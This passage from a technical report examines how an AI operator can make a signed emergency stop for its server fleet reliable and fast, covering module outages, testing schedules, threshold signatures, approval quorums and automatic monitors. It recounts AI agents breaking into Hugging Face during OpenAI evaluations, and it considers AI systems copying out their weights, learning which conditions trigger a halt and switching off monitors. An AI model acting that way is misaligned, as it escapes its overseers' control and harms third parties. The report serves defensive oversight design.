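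Several of these outages began with maintenance. In July 2025 a technician removing a spare network switch at Google unplugged the active one instead, according to the incident report copied in Pingoru's *We are investigating elevated error rates with multiple products in us-east1* (2025). Google Cloud's *Service Health* history lists Cloud HSM, KMS and the identity service as affected for the same 1 hour and 58 minutes. In July 2026 a repair to an optical device, meant to make Microsoft's network more reliable, led to an outage of about five hours in its West US region. Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026) treats this as a typical way for reliable systems to fail. w.media's *Microsoft Azure outage* reports that engineers traced the problem to abnormal routing after the maintenance. An undated Microsoft notice, *Azure services intermittent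 unavailability in West US*, may describe the same event. It lists two module services, Azure Dedicated HSM and Azure Key Vault Managed HSM, among those affected.

The fibre maintenance of August 2026 shows why an operator has to account for every service that a signature needs. The whole incident lasted 2 hours and 22 minutes, according to Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2026). The product history on the same page shows that key management was affected for 43 minutes and the identity service for 76 minutes. A program that had to log in before signing could therefore have been blocked for at least 76 minutes.

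According to Microsoft Azure's *Azure status history* (2026), the Microsoft identity outage began when engineers restored access to storage that new virtual machines needed. An automatic security policy had wrongly cut off that access. Once it was restored, the waiting tasks all resumed at once and requested identity tokens, which programs use to prove who they are. The requests overloaded the identity service in the eastern US, and automatic rerouting sent the retries to the western US, where they overloaded that service too. Engineers added capacity twice without success, then had to remove all traffic and reintroduce it gradually. An operator with modules in both regions could have lost access to both if its signing host logged in with these tokens.

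Four days later, a transformer failed at one of Microsoft's data centres in the western US. The generators started, but a control system failed to transfer the load to them, and the batteries ran out within minutes. A drill that only checked whether the generators started would have missed this fault.

Distance between regions does not help if the provider distributes the fault to all of them. In June 2025 Google inserted a policy with blank fields into a database that copied it worldwide within seconds, and the software that checked the policies crashed in every region. Willison (2025) quotes Google's explanation that the faulty code had passed a region-by-region rollout because nothing had caused it to run. According to ThousandEyes (2025), control systems could no longer authorize any request. The outage lasted three hours, although TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025) shows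 that every region except one had recovered after two hours. In the Google forum thread *High response times on some KMS decrypt method calls*, a reply to Teban includes key management among the affected services.

A company that sells key management may itself rent servers from a larger cloud provider. An AWS outage in October 2025 lasted about 14 and a half hours, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). It also disrupted key generation and retrieval at CipherStash, a separate company, according to CipherStash's *Ongoing ZeroKMS availability issues in us-east-1* (2025). An operator with one key at AWS and another at such a company would have had two suppliers with a shared weakness.

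An AI system may keep running during an outage in the cloud that hosts it. On 1 and 2 March 2026, AWS lost power in two of the three availability zones (groups of data centres with separate power) of its United Arab Emirates region. Customers couldn't start new servers in the remaining zone, but AWS expected existing ones to keep running, according to its notice in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). An AI system on those servers could have kept running while its operator had trouble with the provider's management tools. The module and the route to the receivers should therefore not depend on the cloud that runs the AI.

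### Clusters, failover and retries

A cluster is a group of modules that hold the same key and can handle the same requests. Software on the signing host sends each request to one module and switches to another (failover) if the request fails.

A module that has lost power causes little delay, because the connection fails quickly. But a frozen module may accept the connection and never reply. If the software waits 30 seconds and tries three times, the operator loses a minute and a half before the second module receives the request. Stop commands are so rare that the host can instead send each one to both modules at once and use the first signature it receives. This works smoothly only if one set of approvals covers both modules.

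Some client software will not use a key that it can find on only one module. AWS's CloudHSM software has this check on by default because a key with no second copy is easy to lose. The check could block signing if one of two modules fails, so an operator with two modules should disconnect one and confirm that the other still signs.

Retrying helps a stop key more than it helps most programs, because one success is enough. If each request independently has a 90% chance of failing, 50 attempts give a 99.5% chance of at least one signature. Every attempt should contain the same command with the same counter value, so that the receivers ignore duplicates. The operator should check whether a failed attempt uses up the approvals. In a lease design, thousands of receivers retrying together could overload the modules, much as the retries overloaded Microsoft's identity service. Each receiver should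 therefore wait a random and increasing time between attempts.

Failover also depends on software that correctly judges whether each machine is working. Microsoft Azure's *Azure status history* (2026) describes an update on 30 September 2026 that restarted network gateways in many regions. The system marked the gateways healthy before they had recovered their routes. The update then moved on to their partners, and some customers lost both. After about 30 minutes, the gateways went back to their last working settings, which they had stored locally. A restarted module may likewise answer on the network while its key is still locked, so only a signature that a receiver accepts shows that the module is ready.

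The day before, an AI service in Sweden had failed because its health check required a connection to a database. When the servers ran short of network connections, they failed the check and automatically restarted, which left fewer servers to handle the load. Service recovered only after engineers removed the database from the check, more than five hours later. An automatic restart could be worse for a module, because it may close a login that several people then have to reopen, so a failed health check should alert somebody instead of restarting the module.

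The signing host should keep its own copy of the module and receiver addresses, as the gateways did with their routes. It could then still find the modules and receivers if the usual address service failed, as AWS's did in October 2025.

### How much a second module helps

Suppose each of two modules is unavailable 0.1% of the time, or almost nine hours a year. If their failures are independent, the chance that both are unavailable at a given moment is

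0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or one in a million, which amounts to 32 seconds a year. But if a tenth of each module's failures also affect the other, the chance is about

0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001,

or one in 10,000, which amounts to 53 minutes a year. The shared failures account for nearly all of it. A third module with the same weakness would hardly change the result, while halving the proportion of shared failures would halve it.

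This method comes from functional safety, the branch of engineering for systems such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. Its main international standard, IEC 61508, calls the proportion of shared failures the beta factor. The standard's scoring tables give values up to about a tenth, depending on how well the designers separated the equipment.

Cloud outage records give a rough check on both assumptions. IsDown has counted three CloudHSM incidents since May 2020, two of which appear to be the same outage. The two distinct outages lasted about 22 hours in total, or 0.05% of the time up to October 2025, so 0.1% is a reasonable assumption for a rented module. A tenth looks too optimistic for two modules in one region, because most of the outages above affected a whole region.

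Separate zones protect against some failures. Google Cloud (2026) reports that a zone in London lost power for several hours in October 2026 and that moving work to other zones caused brief errors across the region. Google's product history doesn't list key management or Cloud HSM among the affected services. A notice in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* shows that AWS's storage service in the Emirates continued normally after the first zone failed but not after the second. Two modules in different regions would have survived both events, but perhaps not Google's worldwide failure of June 2025.

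### Faults that stay hidden until the emergency

The calculation above assumes that somebody notices a failure and repairs it. A locked account or a wrong public key in the receivers can stay hidden until the next test. If such faults appear at a rate λ and the operator tests at intervals of T, a fault has existed for half an interval on average when the test reveals it. The average chance that the system fails when somebody needs it is therefore about

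λ × T / 2,

as long as the result is small. Suppose there is one hidden fault in 100,000 hours, or about one every 11 years. With a test every year (8,760 hours), the chance of failure is 0.00001 × 8,760 / 2, or 4.4%. With a test every month (730 hours), it is 0.37%.

The second row shows the standard method's results for two modules tested at the same time, again on the assumption that a tenth of the faults affect both.

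| Arrangement | Yearly test | Monthly test | Weekly test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One module | 4.4% | 0.37% | 0.08% |
| Two modules | 0.65% | 0.04% | 0.009% |

One module tested monthly is more likely to work than two modules tested yearly. Monthly testing also costs much less than a second module, so an operator who can't yet afford a second one should start by testing more often.

An operator with two modules can improve on these figures by testing them alternately, one every two weeks. Each module still gets a monthly test, but a fault that affects both stays hidden for half as long. This works only if staff test the other module immediately after any failure.

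IEC 61508 sorts safety functions needed less than once a year into four safety levels by their chance of failure. A 4.4% chance falls into the lowest level, 0.37% into the second and 0.04% into the third. An operator can't claim a level from the arithmetic alone, because the standard also sets requirements for design, software and maintenance.

Frequent tests raise the risk of a false stop because an intruder on the signing host may be able to replace a test message with a real stop during a drill, as the previous section described. Weekly tests would give an intruder 52 chances a year to do this, compared with 12 for monthly tests. If each approval covers only one exact message, the operator can safely test every week. Otherwise, a monthly test is probably a better compromise.

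### A test that covers the whole route

The formula assumes that the test reveals every hidden fault. Suppose a monthly check finds only 60% of them and a yearly drill finds the rest. The chance of failure is then 0.6 × 0.37% + 0.4 × 4.4%, or about 2%, which is more than five times the chance with a monthly test that finds every fault.

A module's built-in self-test misses much of what an emergency stop depends on. Under FIPS 140-3, a module checks that nobody has altered its firmware and runs its algorithms on fixed data with a known answer. The algorithm test uses a separate test key, so it can pass even if somebody has deleted the stop key. The self-test also can't detect an expired certificate on the signing host, an approver with a broken token, a firewall that blocks the command, or receivers that hold an old public key.

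A full test sends a harmless message along the route of a real stop:

1. A person with authority orders the test through the channel they would use in an emergency.
2. Three approvers respond from wherever they are, with their own tokens.
3. The signing host prepares a command in the usual format, except that its action field contains "test" instead of "halt".
4. The module signs it with the stop key.
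5. The command travels to all 10,000 servers by the production network.
6. Each receiver verifies it with the code it would use for a real stop, records the result and sends an acknowledgement.
7. Staff compare the acknowledgements with the list of servers and investigate every one that is missing.

The word "test" has to be inside the signed command. If staff switch the receivers to a test mode, some may stay in that mode and ignore a real stop. A programming mistake could also make receivers treat a test as a real stop, so the operator should try any new version of the receiver software on a few idle servers before sending a test to the whole fleet.

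Including every server in the test is worthwhile. If 1% of them have the wrong public key, a test on 100 servers chosen at random has a 37% chance of missing the problem. If one command covers the fleet, sending the test message to every server takes no more signatures than sending it to 100.

Acknowledgements show that the receivers accept a command but not that they can stop the machines. The operator should therefore also send a real halt to a small group of servers during planned maintenance, choosing a different group each time. Over several months, the tests should cover both modules, both signing hosts, both routes and different groups of approvers. The operator should also send some deliberately invalid commands, such as expired ones or ones addressed to another fleet, to confirm that the receivers reject them.

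### Modules from different makers

Using modules from different makers, with receivers that accept either key, removes one source of shared failures. However, a thief then needs only one key to cause a false stop. The signing host may still be a shared weakness if one program operates both modules. Giving each module a separate host, with its own certificate, account and network connection, would reduce this risk.

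### Threshold signatures

A threshold signature needs several devices that each hold one share of a private key, and no device ever holds the whole key. FROST is a threshold method for Schnorr signatures, which include Ed25519. The Internet Research Task Force published the FROST specification as RFC 9591 in 2024.

In a Schnorr signature, the signer picks a one-time number k and computes z = k + c·s, where s is the private key and c is a hash of the message and some public values. In FROST, each device computes part of z from its share of the private key and its one-time numbers, and a coordinator adds up the parts.

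The shares in the earlier example with the prime 31 show how this works. Three people held the shares 12, 21 and 3, and the secret was 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 3, or 7. Suppose c is 5 and the three devices choose the one-time numbers 2, 9 and 6. Their parts, all modulo 31, are:

- 2 + 5 × 3 × 12 = 27
- 9 − 5 × 3 × 21 = 4
- 6 + 5 × 3 = 21

The sum is 52, which leaves a remainder of 21. A single signer with k = 17 and s = 7 would get the same result, because 17 + 5 × 7 also leaves 21. The real protocol gives each device two one-time numbers and ties them to the message, which prevents an attacker from combining parts of several signatures into a forgery.

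Signing takes two rounds. The devices first send the coordinator public values derived from their one-time numbers, then receive the message and return their parts of the signature. The result can be an ordinary Ed25519 signature, so receivers need only one public key and no new code. If a device drops out between the rounds, the coordinator has to start again with another device. A compromised device can spoil an attempt, but the coordinator can identify it and exclude it from the next attempt.

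The table compares FROST with simpler arrangements. It assumes that each module is unavailable 0.1% of the time, that a thief has a 0.1% chance of getting the key or share in it within a year, and that these events are independent.

| Arrangement | Signature unavailable | Theft sufficient for a false stop, per year |
|---|---|---|
| One module | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Two keys, receivers accept either | 0.0001% | 0.2% |
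| Two keys, receivers require both | 0.2% | 0.0001% |
| FROST, any two of three modules | 0.0003% | 0.0003% |

FROST is the only arrangement here that greatly improves both figures, although shared faults would reduce the improvement. It adds little risk that theft will cause a false stop, but an intruder who controls the coordinator could still mislead the devices about a message's purpose. Each device should therefore check the command or collect approvals itself.

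FROST would be hard to put into practice. PKCS#11 has no standard FROST mechanism, so the operator would have to use modules that accept custom code or keep the shares on ordinary computers, where they are easier to copy. RFC 9591 lets the operator choose how to generate the key. If one computer creates the key and distributes the shares, that computer briefly holds the whole key. A device that reuses its one-time numbers, for instance after somebody restores a virtual machine, can reveal its share. FROST is also vulnerable to a future quantum computer, so it is unsuitable for chips that will carry a fixed public key into the late 2030s.

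### Stop commands signed in advance

An operator can also have the module sign a stop command in advance and store copies in several places. The signed command then works even if every module and cloud identity service is down, as long as it can reach the receivers.

The command should expire. If the approvers sign a new one every month that is valid for two months, the operator will always have a valid command for at least a month after losing the module. That should be enough time to install a replacement if the receivers can accept a new public key.

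Receivers that accept a command only if its counter number is higher than the last one will reject the stored command after any later drill. If the stored command has number 41 and the next drill uses 42, the approvers should sign a replacement with number 43 before they finish the drill. The operator can also use this rule to cancel a stolen command, by sending the fleet a signed test with a higher number. A server that is offline when the test is sent will still obey the stolen command until it expires.

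Signing the stop command in advance adds a risk of a false stop, because anyone who obtains the signed command can halt the fleet without an approver, a module or any technical skill. A thief could cause only one halt, since they wouldn't have the signing key. The operator can reduce the risk by encrypting the command and using Shamir's method to divide the decryption key among the five approvers, so that any three can open it. This keeps the three-of-five rule without needing the module during an emergency. I think it is the best inexpensive backup for an operator with a single module, although it can't work where each receiver requires a signature on a fresh nonce.

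## Measuring the time from decision to halt

An emergency stop can work but still come too late. The delay has eight parts: detection, decision, approval, login, signing, distribution, verification and the halt itself. Makers of hardware security modules publish figures mainly for signing, which is usually one of the shortest parts. Few organizations publish how long their staff take to notice a problem and act on it, though OpenAI did so after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

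### How long OpenAI took to stop its agents

The technical report from OpenAI gives these times:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | On-call staff investigate an alert and advise that no stop is necessary |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the evaluation runs |
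| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and blocks new runs |
| 23 July | The model family's known workloads are down |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version of the model |

The agents first obtained data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on 11 July, and the last step against the company in OpenAI's timeline came about 44 hours later. The alert that led OpenAI to act came six and a half days after that, on 19 July, so even an instant halt would have been too late for Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already ended the attack itself, two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

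OpenAI's responders first stopped runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. Under the company's later rule, which allows 30 minutes to show that an alarm is false, they would have paused the activity by 12:33, about five hours earlier.

Another ten days passed before OpenAI shut down the last version of the model. Part of that time reflects later decisions to stop more systems, so it does not measure how fast staff carried out a single order. But a stop command can reach only the machines on the operator's list, so faster signing would not help stop an unlisted copy.

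A fast halt achieves little if the operator restarts before finding out what went wrong. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July after an earlier incident, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July.

OpenAI reported these response times itself. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, published an independent analysis on 26 August, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their analysis therefore does not cover the alert of 19 July or what followed.

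### Latency and throughput

Latency is the time one signature takes, and throughput is the number of signatures a system completes each second. The time needed to sign a single fleet-wide command depends on latency, while the time needed to sign 10,000 separate commands depends mainly on throughput.

A system can have high throughput and still be slow for a program that uses it badly. Suppose a request takes 25 milliseconds to travel from the signing host to the module and back. A host that waits for each answer before sending the next request gets at most 40 signatures a second, even if the module can produce 1,000. Signing for 10,000 servers then takes over four minutes instead of ten seconds. To use the module's full capacity, the host has to keep about

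1,000 × 0.025 = 25

requests in progress at once. Thales recommends a round trip of 25 milliseconds or less between its key-management software and a network module, and reports that performance falls as the delay grows.

When a module receives more requests than it can process, the requests wait in a queue. Thales' *AWS XKS Performance Summary* describes a laboratory test in which requests passed through a key manager to a network module. The system met a response-time target of 250 milliseconds up to about 500 requests a second. Under heavier load, throughput stayed near 500, but response times rose as high as 508 milliseconds. The test used requests from an external key store rather than signing requests, but signing requests queue in the same way. An operator should therefore keep the stop key off a module that other programs use heavily.

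### What makers and cloud providers publish

Most available speed figures come from companies that sell or rent the modules. The rates Thales gives for its Luna network modules rise with the price category, from "standard" to "maximum" performance. AWS measured CloudHSM with a Java program that sent many requests in parallel from one server. The server was in the same availability zone as one of the modules, so AWS's figures include little network delay.

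Microsoft sells two services, Managed HSM and Azure Cloud HSM. Its *Scaling guidance*, in the edition for its Chinese cloud, gives rates for Managed HSM from an internal test that used one key for five minutes under the best conditions. Microsoft's *Service limits* gives the rates for Azure Cloud HSM. Each service divides its work among three partitions, and the rates below are for one partition. The YubiHSM 2 rate in the table is calculated from the time that Yubico's *YubiHSM 2 Device Specifications* gives for one signature on an idle module.

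The last column shows how long each system would take to sign separate commands for 10,000 servers with ECDSA on the P-256 curve.

| System | P-256 signatures a second | RSA-2048 signatures a second | Time for 10,000 P-256 signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thales Luna S700 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 5 s |
| Thales Luna S750 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 1 s |
| Thales Luna S790 | 22,000 | 10,000 | 0.5 s |
| AWS CloudHSM, two modules | 3,000 | 2,000 | 3.3 s |
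| AWS CloudHSM, six modules | 7,000 | 5,000 | 1.4 s |
| Azure Managed HSM, one partition | 330 | 900 | 30 s |
| Azure Cloud HSM, one partition | 330 | 1,100 | 30 s |
| YubiHSM 2 | 14 | 7 | 12 min |

The fastest system is about 1,600 times as fast as the slowest, but even the YubiHSM 2 takes only 73 milliseconds for one fleet-wide command. An operator who sends such commands has no reason to pay for a faster module.

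Whether RSA or ECDSA is faster depends on the product. Thales' modules sign about twice as fast with ECDSA P-256 as with RSA-2048, while Microsoft's services sign about three times as fast with RSA as with ECDSA. Speed also depends on the hardware generation. A cluster of two of AWS's older modules produced 500 P-256 signatures a second, compared with 3,000 for the current type.

Adding modules doesn't always increase speed in proportion. In AWS's test, six modules produced only 2.3 times as many P-256 signatures as two. AWS does not explain why, but the single server running the test may have limited the rate. Microsoft advises customers who need a guaranteed rate to plan on the capacity of one partition, because the others are sometimes down for repairs or updates.

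Independent measurements of modules are harder to find. *Keys in the Clouds* (2018), a paper on sharing keys among several devices, reports a test of a secure enclave, which is a protected area inside an ordinary processor. The enclave produced 10,000 P-256 signatures in 1.67 seconds on average, or about 6,000 a second. That is faster than many of the modules in the table, so buyers of a module pay mainly for protection rather than speed.

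### How much slower ML-DSA is

The time to sign with ML-DSA, the quantum-resistant scheme recommended earlier for receivers with fixed public keys, varies because the signer may need several tries. It checks each candidate signature and discards any that would reveal something about the private key.

*AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* (2026) reports tests of a plug-in board running ML-DSA-65, a larger version of the scheme. At best, the board took 2.1 milliseconds per signature, or 480 signatures a second, but that benchmark used a message that needed few attempts. Ordinary messages need two to three times as many clock cycles, which suggests about 4 to 6 milliseconds. Each signature took 17 to 21 milliseconds when the board had to decrypt the private key from its vault every time. At that speed, signing 10,000 separate commands would take about three minutes.

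For a single fleet-wide command, the slowest signing times matter more than the average. In *Benchmarking NIST-Standardised ML-KEM and ML-DSA on ARM Cortex-M0+* (2026), signing with ML-DSA-44 on a small microcontroller took 183 milliseconds on average over 10,000 runs, but one run in a hundred took 584 milliseconds or longer. Even the slow runs would add little time to a stop that needs human approval. An operator who sends 10,000 separate commands can use the average to estimate the total signing time, because slow and fast signatures largely balance out.

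### Throttling, logins and restarts

Cloud providers often limit how many requests a customer can make, and this throttling can delay a stop even when the modules have spare capacity. AWS's *Request quotas* lists separate default limits of 1,000 requests a second for elliptic-curve, RSA and ML-DSA keys in KMS, the company's key-management service. An example on the same page still uses older figures of 300 for elliptic curves and 500 for RSA, so a customer should check the limit on its own account. AWS raises these limits on request.

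All programs in an account share the limit within a region. If another program is using 900 of the 1,000 requests a second, the illustrative operator's 10,000 separate commands take 100 seconds instead of ten. An intruder with no right to use the stop key could still delay a stop by controlling any program with access to an elliptic-curve key in the account and flooding the service with requests. The operator can prevent this by putting the stop key and its signing host in an account that nothing else uses. Both need to be there because AWS counts requests against the account that makes them, even if another account owns the key.

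CloudHSM returns an error when its modules are too busy. AWS's client software then retries up to three times, waiting longer before each attempt. If a program submits 10,000 requests at once, some may fail every attempt, and the servers they were meant for will never receive a command. The program should keep its own list of unsigned commands and keep submitting them until the list is empty. Microsoft does not throttle signing on Managed HSM, so the hardware limits the signing rate there.

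Logging in can be slower than signing. HashiCorp, which makes software for managing passwords and keys, reported in *Increased Authentication Latency with AWS CloudHSM hsm2m.medium Instance Type* that logins on AWS's current type of module became much slower when many programs logged in at once. AWS corrected the fault in December 2025, and HashiCorp could not reproduce it afterwards. But customers with clusters created before 20 December have to reset their users' passwords to benefit. An operator who installed the new firmware but skipped that step could discover the delay during an emergency, when several systems reconnect at once.

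Restarting a module can take longer than logging in to it, because the module has to start its firmware and run its self-tests, the signing host has to reconnect, and approvers may have to unlock the key again. The operator should measure the time from switching on the power to the first signature that a receiver accepts. If this takes ten minutes, the operator can stop the fleet during that time only with a second module or a command signed in advance.

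### One command, separate commands and leases

The number of signatures for 10,000 servers depends on the design:

| Design | Signatures needed | Load on a module that signs 1,000 a second |
|---|---|---|
| One command for the fleet | 1 | A few milliseconds |
| A separate command for each server | 10,000 | 10 seconds |
| Leases renewed every 60 seconds | 167 a second | 17% of capacity |
| Leases renewed every 10 seconds | 1,000 a second | All of its capacity |

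A module should never run at full capacity, because it cannot catch up after an interruption. If the module pauses for 30 seconds while serving leases renewed every minute, about 5,000 requests are waiting when it resumes. It can produce 833 extra signatures a second, so it clears the backlog in six seconds. With renewals every ten seconds, a five-second pause also leaves 5,000 requests waiting, but the module has no spare capacity to clear them. The requests stay late until the operator brings in the second module or some leases expire.

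For the systems in the earlier table, the time to sign 10,000 commands is also the shortest possible interval for renewing 10,000 leases. One Azure partition could renew them every minute, but all three partitions together would produce 990 signatures a second, slightly too few to renew them every ten seconds. A YubiHSM 2 would need at least 12 minutes to renew them all.

Shorter leases make a deliberate halt faster but leave less time for repairs. With three-minute leases renewed every minute, each server stops two to three minutes after renewals end. With 30-second leases renewed every ten seconds, each server stops after 20 to 30 seconds, so a module that needs a minute to restart would halt the whole fleet. Three-minute leases seem the better choice at this scale, with a separate stop command for anything more urgent.

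### Waiting for the approvers

Human approval takes far longer than computing the signature. In *Keys in the Clouds*, a smart card in a USB reader took 1.28 seconds to produce an RSA-3072 signature. An approver needs minutes to hear the alarm, find the card, read the command and decide.

A simple model shows how the size of the quorum affects the wait. Suppose each approver takes ten minutes to respond on average and is equally likely to respond in any given minute, however long the wait has already been. If their responses are independent, the average time until M of N have approved is

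10 × (1/N + 1/(N − 1) + … + 1/(N − M + 1)) minutes.

The first term is the average wait for the quickest of N people, the second is the average further wait for the quickest of those who remain, and so on. For three of five, the sum is 10 × (1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3), or 7.8 minutes.

| Rule | Average wait | One time in twenty, the wait is longer than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 2.0 min | 6 min |
| 2 of 5 | 4.5 min | 11 min |
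| 3 of 5 | 7.8 min | 17 min |
| 3 of 7 | 5.1 min | 11 min |
| 5 of 5 | 22.8 min | 46 min |

These numbers are illustrative and leave out approvers who cannot respond at all, but they add a reason to recruit more approvers. Requiring three of seven is almost as fast as requiring two of five and, based on the previous calculations, protects better against compromised approvers.

A slow quorum can make a stop command expire before anyone signs it. Approvers ought to see the exact command, including its expiry time, so the signing host has to set that time before they respond. If the command is valid for five minutes, the third approval comes too late about 69% of the time in this model. If it is valid for 30 minutes, that falls to 0.1%. But a longer validity period gives an intruder more time to use a stolen command.

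Using a separate command with a fresh nonce for each server creates a similar problem. If a receiver accepts its nonce for only a minute, the nonce will usually have expired by the third approval. The approvers also can't read 10,000 separate commands in an emergency. They should approve one order to halt the fleet, and the program that checks their approvals should collect the nonces afterwards.

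### Reaching the servers and halting them

The time to distribute a command depends mostly on how the receivers get it. Light in an optical fibre takes about five milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres, so distance adds only a fraction of a second anywhere on Earth. But a host that contacts 10,000 servers one after another, at 50 milliseconds each, needs more than eight minutes. Contacting 100 at a time reduces this to five seconds. If the receivers instead check for new commands once a minute, a new command reaches them after 30 seconds on average and 60 at most.

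If the host contacts servers one at a time and waits 30 seconds for each one that fails to answer, 100 unresponsive servers delay the stop command to the servers after them by 50 minutes. The host should send the command to all the servers first and retry the unresponsive ones later.

Verification takes almost no time on an ordinary server. In *Evaluating Post-Quantum and Hybrid Signatures for Blockchains*, Mikhaiel and Ghadafi (2026) measured 32.8 microseconds on a laptop for ECDSA with Bitcoin's curve. Falcon-512, a quantum-resistant scheme that NIST is still standardizing, took 30.1 microseconds, and ML-DSA took somewhat longer than ECDSA. Simple controllers are slower, and the microcontroller in the Cortex-M0+ benchmark took 44 to 120 milliseconds to verify an ML-DSA signature, depending on the version, though the time hardly varied between runs.

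Receivers should verify signatures themselves instead of sending them to a module. Microsoft's Managed HSM verifies only 130 P-256 signatures a second per partition, so 10,000 receivers that relied on one partition would need 77 seconds to verify a stop command. They also couldn't act on the command while the module was down.

The halt itself can take longer than all the computing steps that lead to it. Kubernetes, a widely used program for running jobs on many servers, by default gives a job 30 seconds to finish its work before ending it by force. A training run that saves its progress first may need several minutes. Cutting the power takes effect almost immediately but loses unsaved work and may damage data.

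### Which part of the delay is longest

The table combines these ranges with an example in which the illustrative operator sends one command to the whole fleet. The example starts when someone in authority gives the order.

| Part | Range | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Eight days in OpenAI's case | Before the order |
| Decision | 5 h 34 min in OpenAI's case, or 30 min under its later rule | Before the order |
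| Approval | 2 to 23 min on average in the model | 470 s |
| Login | Assumed | 5 s |
| Signing | 2 ms for one signature to 12 min for 10,000 | 0.03 s |
| Distribution | 5 s to 8 min, depending on the method | 5 s |
| Verification | 0.03 to 120 ms | Under 0.001 s |
| Halt | Almost immediate to several minutes | 30 s |
| Total after the order | | About 510 s |

Approval takes 92% of the total time. If the operator sends separate commands instead, signing adds ten seconds. A second module working in parallel would save five of those seconds, while two more approvers would save almost three minutes on average. The module's speed matters only if the operator uses a slow model and sends separate commands. A YubiHSM 2 would then need 12 minutes to sign them, longer than the approvers took to respond.

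If the operator has a pre-signed command that needs no further approval, the total falls to about 35 seconds, nearly all of it for halting the jobs. Faster approvals or signatures then no longer help, and the operator has to choose between ending jobs cleanly and cutting their power.

An operator can replace these assumptions with its own measurements by recording the time of each step during drills. The computers' clocks have to agree, and at least some drills should be unannounced, including at night. The slowest results are more informative than the average. The operator should also record when the last server acknowledges the command, because a fleet takes an hour to stop if 9,900 servers stop in a second and 100 take an hour.

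### What speed an operator needs

Makers of industrial machines derive the necessary speed from the danger. ISO 13855, a standard for placing safety devices such as light curtains, uses a formula of the form

S = K × T + C,

where S is the minimum distance between the device and the danger, K is how fast a person approaches, T is how long the machine takes to stop, and C is an extra allowance. For a person walking at 1.6 metres a second towards a machine that stops in half a second, the device has to be at least 0.8 metres away, plus the allowance. If the machine stops more slowly, the designer moves the device further out.

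ISO 13850, the standard for emergency-stop buttons, sets no single stopping time for all machines. It requires the stop function to be always available and to override every other function. Resetting the button must not restart the machine. IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, allows two kinds of emergency stop. Category 0 cuts the power at once. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power, which is safer for a machine that needs its motor to brake. Cutting a server's power immediately corresponds to Category 0, and giving its jobs 30 seconds to finish first corresponds to Category 1.

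Wireless controls are the closest industrial parallel to a lease. IEC 60204-1 requires a machine under wireless control to stop if it receives no valid signal for a set time. Designers accept some unnecessary stops because a machine that nobody can control is more dangerous.

A delayed halt can cost millions of dollars a minute. On 1 August 2012 the US trading firm Knight Capital had new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers. Old code on the eighth kept sending orders after customers' requests had been filled. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's order of October 2013, Knight's system sent more than 4 million orders in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 from customers. The firm lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. At that rate, the 7.8-minute wait for three of five approvers would cost about $80 million, and ten seconds of signing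 would cost $1.7 million.

A faster signature would not have helped Knight either. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened, but Knight had not designed those messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Knight also had no procedure for such an incident. Staff tried to repair the system while it was running, and made the problem worse when they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly. A rehearsed procedure for stopping all trading before looking for the cause would have been safer.

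An AI operator can estimate how much time it has in the same way, by dividing the harm it could tolerate by the rate at which harm would accumulate. If an AI system could copy its own model weights out of the data centre in 20 minutes, detection, decision and halt together have to take less than 20 minutes. In the Hugging Face attack, more than 11 hours passed between the first disclosure of data and the first command that agents ran on the company's servers. A three-person quorum would have been fast enough if somebody had noticed the attack. Attacks may become faster as AI systems improve, so the operator should repeat the estimate for each new model.

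### Stops that need no signature

If the estimate leaves only seconds, a local automatic stop can respond in time but a quorum cannot. A receiver or a separate monitor watches for a defined condition, such as an unexpected connection to the internet, and halts the affected server without waiting for a signed command. It works even when the module is down, the approvers are asleep or an attacker is discarding messages. The Securities and Exchange Commission already required this kind of control in trading before Knight's losses. Its market-access rule requires brokers to have automatic limits that block orders above a preset amount, and the commission found that Knight had not connected its limits to the system that sent the orders.

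Automatic stops increase the risk of false stops because no person checks the alarm first. If the monitor on each of 10,000 servers raises one false alarm every ten years, the operator gets 1,000 false alarms a year. Stopping only the affected server for an hour each time would lose about 0.001% of the fleet's computing time, but halting the whole fleet each time would stop it almost three times a day. The operator could require alarms from 50 servers within a minute before halting everything. Independent false alarms would practically never reach that threshold, but a faulty update to the monitoring software could trigger every monitor at once.

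An attacker can also exploit an automatic stop by creating the condition that triggers it, which may be much easier than stealing a stop key. An AI system that has learned which conditions trigger a halt may avoid them, and one that has taken control of a server could switch off a monitor that runs there as ordinary software. A monitor in separate hardware is harder to disable, but it detects less of what the software is doing.

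The hardest problem is defining the condition for an automatic stop. OpenAI's staff investigated an alert on 27 June and concluded that the run could continue. An automatic rule would have stopped the run, but it would presumably have stopped many harmless runs too, and staff who are often interrupted tend to raise the threshold or switch the rule off.

For most fleets, it makes sense to require more approval for stops that affect more machines. A monitor can pause a single job or server in seconds, since a mistake there does little harm. Any one approver could pause the whole fleet, which takes two minutes on average in the model above, but restarting it would require three approvers. The wait for a quorum then prolongs false stops instead of delaying real ones. The drawback is that one dishonest approver can halt the fleet until three others restart it. If each approver has a 5% risk of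 being compromised, as assumed earlier, the chance that at least one of the five is compromised is 22.6%. A hospital's supplier might find that unacceptable, but a laboratory testing a model that can attack other companies' computers should probably accept it.
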